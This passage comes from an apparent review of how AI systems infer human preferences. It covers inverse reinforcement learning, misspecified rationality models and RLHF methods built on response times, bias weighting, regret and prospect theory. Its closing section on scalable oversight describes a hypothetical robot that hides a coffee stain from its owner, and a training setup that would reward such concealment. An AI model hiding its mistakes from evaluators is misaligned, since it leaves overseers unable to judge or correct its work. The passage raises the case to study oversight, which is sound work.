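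The advantage almost disappeared with human data. In one game, a player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the new model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they grouped the rounds by difficulty, the new model did slightly worse. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best existing approach. The estimated amounts of thinking made sense, since they were larger for stronger chess players and for games with longer time limits. An assistant could use these estimates to judge when somebody needs a hint, even if they barely improve its predictions.

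*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, using records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Its method trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, with a rough estimate for everything later. Another network sets how much each planner contributes, based on the current situation. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's actual choice in episodes not used for training.

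| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward inference | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Same planning depth everywhere | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting the planners' foresight improved their predictions, and letting it vary improved them more. Plain imitation still predicted best, but it doesn't show what people want. The learned reward function favoured stepping forward in every type of situation the researchers compared, including those where participants mostly stood still. It therefore separated the wish to cross from the need to wait for a car.

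The better human model hardly changed the inferences about what people wanted. The reward functions from the new and the standard method had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Training the same method twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88, so switching methods made little more difference than retraining the same one. But in the simulations by Chan and colleagues, a wrong human model could make the inferences badly wrong. The tasks may explain the difference, because a doughnut shop tempts people away from their goal, while short-sighted and far-sighted pedestrians both want to reach the other side safely.

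## What goes wrong when the model of the person is wrong

An agent that infers a person's wishes from her behaviour can fail in two ways that more data will not fix. First, several goals may fit her behaviour equally well. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, and they ask whether behaviour could ever determine what she wants. Second, the agent's model of how she decides may be wrong and lead it to infer the wrong goal. Research on this second problem, called misspecification, examines how much harm a wrong assumption causes.

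### Opposite goals that fit the same behaviour

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best action the same. So does adding points for entering a state and subtracting the right number for leaving it, because the two cancel out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that these cancelling points remain undetermined even when the human model is correct.

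Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that does real damage. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns her wishes into actions, biases included. To give the robot every advantage, they assume that it already knows what she would do in every situation. It only has to work out which planner and which reward function lie behind her behaviour. Suppose she always walks around the pale rug. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

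- She is rational and values exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1 point and every other action earns 0.
- She is anti-rational and always picks the option she likes least. Each action she takes costs 1 point and every other action costs 0.
- She is indifferent. Nothing earns points, and her planner produces the same actions whatever she wants.

A robot that modeled a person as fully rational would treat every mistake she made as something she wanted. If it modeled her as anti-rational, always choosing what she wants least, it would try to bring about whatever she avoids. If it modeled her as indifferent to every outcome, it would have no reason to help her.

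When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour is a million characters long. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running its planner on its reward function also reproduces her behaviour. The rational explanation needs this program plus a line or two that awards a point for whatever the program does. The other two need about as little extra, so all three are close to the shortest possible length.

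A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also record which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But even without the conjecture, simplicity can't single out the sensible explanation. Reversing both its planner and its reward function takes only two minus signs, so an explanation that attributes exactly the opposite wishes to the person is always about as simple.

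A robot that gets a person's reward function wrong could perform very badly. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the robot does, the person's behaviour is consistent with some reward function under which the robot's regret is at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be.

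### Perfect prediction does not reveal mistakes

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had isolated the same difficulty in 2015. He imagined giving an AI unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking it to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it far from solved.

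A perfect successor to Centaur would amount to such a table. It would even contain the woman's answer if asked whether she regretted a doughnut. But her answer is only more behaviour, so the assistant would still need an assumption about when her answers are honest and well considered.

A more accurate model of a person doesn't help an AI make better decisions than she does, because it only shows the AI how to act as she does, mistakes included. To do better, the AI also needs a model of her errors so that it can discard them, and Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't produce one, because it rewards predicting good and bad decisions alike. Cognitive science might, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined. He thinks a simple model of errors is roughly right for narrow tasks where people are nearly rational,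 such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Assumptions that could break the tie

Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption from outside the data. The most natural assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the anti-rational explanation. This assumption is easy to defend for someone crossing a room, but harder for someone choosing a pension, who won't see the result for decades. It is wrong for a dieter who gives in to doughnuts on most days. The assumption is therefore safest in simple tasks, where people least need an agent's help.

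Without restrictions, behaviour can't separate a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. A designer can also begin with tasks whose goal is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server who earns a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is fixed, the server's choices can reveal beliefs about the odds. Another common restriction is that people's beliefs match the true odds, which the paper describes as a strong assumption. It suits a commuter who has driven the same road for years, but not a walker who doesn't know that the noodle shop is closed.

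Human judgement is another possible source. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building some of them into AI systems. But people only partly share these assumptions. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and a person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions. An agent that relied on one group's judgements might treat another group's values as errors.

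Looking inside the decision process could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent holds one particular pair of cards. She may stay in because she wants the money and has worked out that he is unlikely to have the pair. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has it. Staying in fits both of these opposite wishes. If she were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner. But this works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain have no labels to read.

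An agent can also run experiments to identify a user's biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) discusses people who learn more from good news than from bad. A user who adjusts her estimates twice as much after a pleasant surprise as after an unpleasant one will behave like a user who learns equally from both but whose pleasant surprises are twice as large. An assistant that only watches can't tell these users apart, but one that set some of the rewards itself would know how large the surprises were. Such experiments can decide between a few candidate biases, but they can't remove the general ambiguity, which remains even though Armstrong and Mindermann's robot already knows how the user would respond to any experiment.

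### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an agent could learn people's biases if it made a few of these assumptions. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were prone to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that made random errors.

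A neural network served as the planner. In one step, the researchers gave it a grid and a reward function and adjusted the network until it produced the person's actions. In another, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the actions matched. The method assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar grids. One version was given the rewards behind 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. Another was given none of the rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal, so it began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner.

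To score an inferred reward function, the researchers had an ideal planner pursue it and measured how much of the best possible true reward the planner earned. These are the averages over all the simulated people:

| Method | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, knowing some rewards | 89.5% |
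| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with outside help. The method that started from nothing made the best predictions, yet the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless, which illustrates Christiano's point. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the actions of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the method that started from a perfect planner.

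The network was also an imprecise planner. For people who planned perfectly, replacing it with an exact planning formula raised the score from about 87% to 98%. The same formula scored 96% to 99% for people who were prone to temptation or misjudged risks, even though it did not account for these biases, probably because biased people who still end up at the best square reveal where it is. The formula scored only 9% for people whose one fault was random error. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss from imprecise planning may now be much smaller. Better networks would still need a starting assumption, because that need is logical.

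### How far a small error can spread

No designer will ever have a perfect human model, so it matters greatly whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it sometimes doesn't and gives conditions under which it does.

Suppose a woman sets a lamp with a slider that runs from 0 to 1, and a robot has to infer her favourite setting from her choices. She likes near-darkness, and her choices almost always follow the robot's Boltzmann model, but she wildly overvalues a tiny range of settings next to 1. The range is so narrow that she rarely chooses a setting in it, so the model's predictions are almost perfect. But if the robot sees only one choice and that choice falls in the range, the robot will infer that she likes full brightness. Hong and colleagues prove that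 whenever actions vary continuously, a quirk like this exists for any set of observations and any human model, however small the allowed difference in behaviour. The quirk can push the squared error in the inferred reward above half of its largest possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the robot observed.

Their more hopeful result limits the error:

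expected (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ is the number that describes what the woman wants, such as her favourite setting, and θ̂ is the robot's estimate of it. If her wishes take several numbers to describe, the left side adds up the squared errors. D measures how far the human model is from her true behaviour. In any one situation, this distance is

Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the true probability that she takes action *a* and q(a) is the probability the model gives. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and D is its average over the situations she gets into. If she walks around the rug 73% of the time and the model predicts 58%, the divergence is about 0.05. Finally, c measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes one value of θ from another. With c at 2 and D at 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about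 0.22. Halving the divergence halves the limit.

The robot picks the θ̂ that makes its model fit her behaviour best. The true θ fits less well only because the model is wrong, and the loss of fit, in average log-probability per action, is at most D. Hong and colleagues assume that the model is strongly log-concave, so the fit has a single peak and drops by at least c/2 times the squared distance from it. Therefore c/2 times the squared error is at most D, which gives the formula. The limit covers only error from a wrong model, because Hong and colleagues assume that the right model would have recovered θ exactly from the same data.

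The assumption fails when an action makes sense for both low and high values of θ but not for values in between. Hong and colleagues give an example on a small grid, which can be adapted to a town. Let θ be a person's taste for meat on a scale from 0 to 10. A steakhouse worth θ to her and a vegetarian cafe worth 10 − θ are to the north, and a noodle shop worth 6 is to the south. She walks north if θ is below 4 or above 6, and south otherwise. When the robot sees her walk north, the likelihood of θ has two separate peaks, and a slight error in the robot's model of her can move its estimate from one peak to the other.

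Even when the assumption holds, c may be so small that the limit is of little use. Suppose θ, how much more she values the detour around the rug than the direct route, can be anywhere from −3 to 3, and her rationality parameter is 1. Someone with a strong preference already takes her favourite route nearly every time, so her behaviour hardly changes if her preference gets stronger. As a result, c is only 0.045, and the same divergence of 0.05 allows a squared error of 2.2. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D when the robot assumes the wrong discount factor. But with five actions and rewards of up to 3, as in their grid tests, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, that limit allows D to be as large as 500, which is too high to guarantee anything useful.

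The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the formulas. In three small grids, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, with lava in the way and a 30% chance of slipping. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. In versions of the computer game Lunar Lander, the robot had to infer where a simulated pilot was trying to land. Some pilots misjudged their engines' power, and others were still learning to fly. In both settings, when the divergence was small, so was the error in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

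Ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. As they moved the robot's human model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards this network, the robot's estimate of the landing site improved. This is encouraging for anyone trying to build better human models, but the test was easy. The robot had to infer only one number, and every step moved its model directly towards the network, whereas a psychologist's next theory may be better than the last in some respects and worse in others.

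### Errors that each method tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors each common human model can tolerate if the robot has unlimited data. The models are perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people value keeping their choices varied as well as the reward. A robot may need only the best policy, but if something could prevent it from carrying out that policy, it also needs to know how the person would rank the alternatives.

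| Assumed model | Errors tolerated when finding the best policy | Errors tolerated when ranking all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong rationality parameter |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

Boltzmann rationality is by far the most robust model. If a woman's rationality parameter is 1 and the robot assumes 3, the robot will eventually conclude that all her preferences are a third as strong as they really are, but it will still rank them correctly. The error matters mainly when the robot has seen little of her behaviour, or has to weigh her wishes against somebody else's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that many learning algorithms could probably do without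 the condition that she takes every action at least occasionally. The condition that she takes the best action more often than any other is more important, and temptation can break it. If someone on a diet buys doughnuts on most days, the robot will infer the wrong optimal policy even with unlimited data.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, however small the error in the discount factor, the result is not guaranteed to be even roughly correct. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still produce a roughly correct result.

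This happens because rewards that cancel out under one discount factor may not cancel out under another. Suppose a woman's discount factor is 0.99, and we add to her reward function 990 points for stepping onto the rug and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping off it one step later. The later penalty is worth 990 to her now, so the additions cancel and her behaviour stays the same. With a factor of 0.98, the penalty would be worth only 980, and every visit to the rug would gain 10 points, as much as delivering the coffee. A robot that assumes 0.98 sees the same behaviour with and without the additions, so it has to infer the same reward function in both cases. But under a factor of 0.98 the two true reward functions are far apart, so the robot must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

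The main weakness of the result is that nobody has wishes like these. The guarantee must hold for every possible reward function, so a single bizarre one is enough to break it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might save some guarantees, but point out that the designer would then have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true one.

Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. A reward function that gives 0.001 for crossing the rug and one that takes away 0.001 are almost the same numerically, yet they make opposite actions optimal. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rankings are opposite. By this measure, small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour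 varies smoothly with reward. For example, a person who prefers the detour by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the direct route by 0.01 takes the detour 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. But the measure doesn't account for how strong a preference is, and both of these people would be happy with either route.

The two teams' results are compatible. Hong and colleagues study a fairly small family of reward functions under a favourable assumption, while Skalse and Abate describe the worst case across all reward functions. Hong and colleagues' experiments are the better guide for a robot that has to infer one landing site. But a designer can't easily rule out the bad cases when an agent has to infer everything a person cares about. Skalse and Abate recommend checking the inferred reward function carefully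 and combining it with other kinds of evidence.

### Options the person never considered

A robot can have the right theory of how a person chooses and still be wrong about what she was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet next to it. If the robot assumes she saw both packets, starts undecided about her taste and uses a rationality parameter of 3, one purchase can make it 95% confident that she likes flashy packaging, and every further purchase will make it more confident. It should learn nothing about her taste from these purchases, because she would have bought the only packet she saw whatever her taste.

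Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best path from the ones she was considering, but the robot assumed she had picked from a different set. Regret was how much worse the robot did than it would have done had it known her real options, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Robot's error | Average regret |
|---|---|
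| It overlooks some of her options, but both sets include the best path | 0.04 |
| It adds options she didn't consider, but both sets include the best path | −0.04 |
| It adds options she didn't consider, including the best path | 0.23 |
| It adds the best path and overlooks some of her options | 2.06 |

The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns any harm into an equal benefit, as long as she would pick the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

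The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one example, the person can choose only between two terrible paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model of her options leaves out the other terrible path and includes several shorter, safer ones that she couldn't take. Her choice is the worst option in that model, so the robot infers that she prefers long paths through lava.

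Small errors in the model of the person can also cause trouble. In another test, the person considered only paths that ended at the square called the goal, because that is what the word suggests to people. The robot's model assumed she had also considered stopping elsewhere and avoiding the lava. As a result, its estimate of what she wanted was badly wrong, with a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers let the robot assume a large set of options, so that it is less likely to overlook one the person really had. This guards against the disasters but not against the mistake about the peanuts, which arises because the robot's set is too large. If she chooses something outside the set, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on cautious behaviour. It gets no such warning when it guesses wrongly about what she noticed. Freedman and colleagues propose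 that the robot look for implausible combinations of options and choices and check them with the person. In the shop, it could ask whether she had seen the cheaper packet.

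## Human feedback and the psychology of the people who give it

A robot that is unsure what a person wants can ask. Companies that train chatbots do this on a large scale by paying people, known as annotators, to compare answers. The trainer still needs a model of human decision making to infer what people value from their replies, even though asking seems more direct than watching what they do.

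### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually has three steps. A chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the one she prefers. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give preferred answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot.

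Psychology enters in the second step, through the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option form of Boltzmann rationality. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the choice she made. If β is 1 and the scores of A and B are 1.5 and 0.5, the model predicts A with a probability of 73%. If she picks A, the penalty −ln(P) is 0.31. If she picks B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together.

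The formula assumes that each answer has a single value that doesn't depend on the annotator or the wording of the question. It also assumes that annotators understand what they are judging and that their mistakes are random. Researchers have proposed replacements for nearly all of these assumptions.

### How long people take to choose

When people pick the better answer, they show which one they prefer but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) illustrates why this matters with an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how strongly people prefer each outcome to the others.

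Hesitation may supply some of the missing information, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. Imagine a marker that starts at 0 and moves as the person gathers evidence. It drifts towards 1 if she likes A better and towards −1 if she likes B better, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She picks A when the marker reaches 1 and B when it reaches −1. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in value between the answers. The model predicts both her choice and her average decision time:

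P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v))

average time = tanh(v) / v

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as v grows. When v is 0, the average time is 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a β of 2, so the drift-diffusion model predicts choices in the standard way and also predicts how long they take.

Adding response times helps most when preferences are strong. With a v of 2, the person picks A 98.2% of the time, and with a v of 3, 99.8%. A trainer would need hundreds of picks to tell these apart. The average times, 0.48 and 0.33, are much easier to distinguish. The two formulas together give v as the average pick divided by the average time, counting a pick of A as 1 and a pick of B as −1.

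In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this rule to find a person's favourite option as quickly as possible. They give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping may be close to buying. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to real people's choices and response times in three datasets, then simulated those people. Using response times reduced the share of wrong recommendations. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model by design, so this test couldn't show whether departures from it matter.

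The rule needs averages, whereas a typical RLHF dataset contains each pair only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train a model to predict the average time, t, for each pair. The obvious next step is to choose the reward difference r that minimises (Y − r·t)², where Y is 1 or −1 depending on the pick. But any error in t would then distort r. Their method first makes a rough estimate r₀ from the picks alone, and then minimises

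(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

where T is the time the annotator really took. When r equals r₀, the terms containing t cancel. Near the right answer, a small error in the predicted time therefore has almost no effect.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences if the trainer uses only picks. With times, it grows roughly in proportion. Their formulas imply the following for a single pair that people judge many times:

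| Drift v | Picks of the better answer | Average time | Picks needed without times, for each pick needed with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

These savings depend on people behaving exactly as the model describes, and none of the experiments used real response times. The largest experiment used a collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images. An existing scoring program stood in for the annotators' tastes, and the drift-diffusion model generated every choice and response time. In this simulation, the method learned the scores more accurately than the standard method did.

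*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah et al., 2026) uses response times to handle disagreement among annotators. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer A, with a v of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a v of −3. A wins 62% of the comparisons, so a standard reward model ranks it higher. But the average v is −0.2, so B is better on average. A reward model can't learn this from picks alone when annotators are anonymous and each judges only one pair.

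Their solution in effect gives faster answers more votes. With the boundaries at 1 and −1, an answer after 0.25 units of time gets about 3 votes, one after 0.5 gets about 1, and one after 1 gets about 0.16. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average of these votes approaches the true average preference as the number of annotators grows. The proof assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before answering. In practice some people answer on less evidence, and the method would give them extra influence as if they had stronger preferences.

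The method was tested on 13,793 real choices, with their response times, by 98 people deciding between a small payment now and a larger one later. Each estimate was scored by how closely its direction matched the average of preferences fitted to each person separately, with 1 being a perfect match. The standard method already scored about 0.994, which left little room for improvement, and the new method scored about 0.998.

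Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) found a larger improvement in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. The data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, one of which they would then receive at random. Given 16 earlier choices from a person outside the training data, the model correctly predicted 63.1% of next choices without response times and 70.5% with them. They also prove that choices alone can be insufficient for adapting to a new person, however many there are, but the proof covers only a simplified one-layer network.

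Kaufmann and colleagues carried out the test closest to RLHF. Their method assumes less than the drift-diffusion model. It only ranks each annotator's own answers by speed, so it never compares a slow reader with a fast one. They applied it to MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers that includes real response times. The response times did not help, and agreement between annotators was a much better guide to the strength of a preference. When the method ranked pairs by how many of four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on a standard test rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary method.

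Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response times were uninformative because the crowdworkers also had to rate their confidence, judge several qualities and justify their choices. Reading time is another likely cause, since a long answer takes longer to read however bad it is. Response times have helped with real people choosing between foods or payments, which are quick to understand, but not with people judging chatbot answers. They might help there too if the annotation task were simpler. For now, there is better evidence for asking several people about the same pair of answers, although this costs several times as much per pair.

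### Lowering beta when a bias is likely

Response times help a trainer measure a preference that an annotator has expressed correctly, but they are less useful when she quickly and confidently picks the wrong answer. In an example by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If such answers dominate the training data, the reward model will learn to give the wrong answer a higher reward.

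Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, respond by giving each comparison its own β. They ask a language model how likely it is that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is D, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a D of 0.1 gives a β of 0.98, and a D of 0.9 gives a β of 0.02, so the reward model almost ignores the comparison. Because D depends on the chosen answer and not just on the question, an annotator who avoids the trap in the Linda problem still counts in full.

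The researchers tested this on nearly 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated the annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of the training comparisons. They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the resulting rewards and measured how often it answered new questions correctly. Before this training, it scored 42.4%.

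| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Neither other fixed values of β nor random ones did better in the case with three biased labels. The adjusted method barely changed the model's score on a general test of truthfulness. On a smaller set of 21 questions, the adjusted method scored 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed values. Its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant because there were so few questions.

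The improvement came from the language model that looked for biases. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the detector was systematically wrong, and reversed its output for those types. In effect, the detector's output determines which human judgements count. This is reasonable for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but harder to defend when somebody prefers a cautious answer and the detector labels that preference loss aversion. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and limit their method to biases that psychologists have documented over many years.

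A low β is also an odd way to describe a biased person, because it means that she chose almost at random, whereas people make the Linda mistake reliably. A full model of the bias would predict her wrong answer, and her choice might still provide some information. Horter and colleagues' method discards the comparison instead, which is safer when nobody has a good model of the bias. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on real annotators' errors, which may be subtler than the errors people make on questions written to expose them.

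### Judging a step by where it leads

Some annotators compare short clips of a robot's behaviour instead of finished answers. The standard formula assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Suppose the household robot loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching the sofa, which is five steps away. In one clip it takes a step towards the sofa, and in another a step away. Both clips contain a reward of −1, so the standard formula predicts that people will be split evenly, but anybody watching would prefer the step towards the sofa.

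Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people judge such clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. From five steps away, the robot can earn at most 10 − 5 = 5. After the good step, its best possible total is still 5, including the point it just lost, so its regret is 0. After the bad step, it is six steps away and its best possible total is −1 + 10 − 6 = 3, so its regret is 2. If negative regret replaces reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and β is 1, people should pick the good step 88% of the time. In a delivery game, this model predicted people's preferences better than the standard one, and the rewards inferred with it led to better behaviour.

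The drawback of regret is that it depends on the best possible behaviour, which depends on the reward function that the system is still trying to learn. Contrastive preference learning, introduced by Joey Hejna and colleagues in 2023, avoids this problem by using regret-based preferences to learn a policy directly, without first learning a reward function. Knox and colleagues also showed that if people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by total reward, the system learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. A robot can act well by choosing the action with the best score at each moment, but it may act badly if it treats those scores as rewards to accumulate.

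The two theories agree when annotators compare two single chatbot answers. Both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction matters more for agents that take many steps, if annotators see only part of the work.

In a 2025 study, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by making people's preferences fit the formula. They showed people the relevant quantities, trained them or reworded the question, and all three methods had some effect. These methods could make feedback easier to interpret, but the results also show that an annotator's stated preference depends on how someone asks for it.

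### Prospect theory as a training objective

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, was an early attempt to put prospect theory into chatbot training. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It does without comparisons and a separate reward model, and trains the chatbot on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. For each answer, r measures how much likelier the chatbot is to produce it than the original version was, on a logarithmic scale. A reference point, z, is the average of r over the chatbot's own answers. Training tries to maximise

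λ_D × s(β(r − z)) for good answers, and λ_U × s(β(z − r)) for bad ones,

where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). As in prospect theory, values depend on a reference point and the curve flattens far from it on either side. Loss aversion would correspond to a λ_U larger than λ_D.

Depending on those two weights, KTO could model human loss aversion or build it into the chatbot, but it usually does neither. Ethayarajh and colleagues set the weights equal by default, so good and bad answers count equally. They recommended changing them mainly to compensate for having more examples of one kind than the other. Nothing in the method estimates how loss-averse a particular annotator is. Raising λ_U makes the chatbot avoid answers that people dislike more strongly, which may be sensible caution but does not correct for anyone's bias. It treats loss aversion as a preference to satisfy, although economists still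 dispute whether it is one.

KTO matched or beat a leading method that needs comparisons, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This is useful because a thumbs-up is cheaper to collect than a comparison. The result is weak evidence for prospect theory, though, because the flat ends of the curve also make training ignore examples that are very hard to fit. Many of these may be labelling errors, and ignoring them would help whether or not the theory is true. *Humanline*, a 2025 successor, uses another part of prospect theory, the distortion of probabilities. It argues that common training methods already produce a similar distortion by accident, and that adding it deliberately lets a chatbot learn as much from old data as from freshly generated answers.

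### What evaluators believe the AI did

All these models assume that the annotator knows what she is judging. Suppose the robot spills coffee on the rug, turns the rug around to hide the stain and delivers what is left. The coffee is worth 10 to its owner, and a stain lowers the trip's value to her by 20. She sees no stain but thinks there is a 10% chance of one, so she rates the trip at 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8. If a system has data showing the stain and interprets her rating as if she knew about it, it will infer that a stain lowers the value by only 2. It will then train the robot to treat hiding a spill as nearly as good as avoiding one.

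Leon Lang and Patrick Forré propose a remedy in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which is for the system to model what the evaluator believes happened and explain her rating by those beliefs instead of by the facts. In the example, it would divide the missing 2 points by her 10% belief and recover the true penalty of 20 points for a stain. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the assumed belief. If she actually believed there was a 5% chance of a stain, she would rate the trip at 9, and a system that assumed 10% would estimate the penalty at 10 points, half the true figure.

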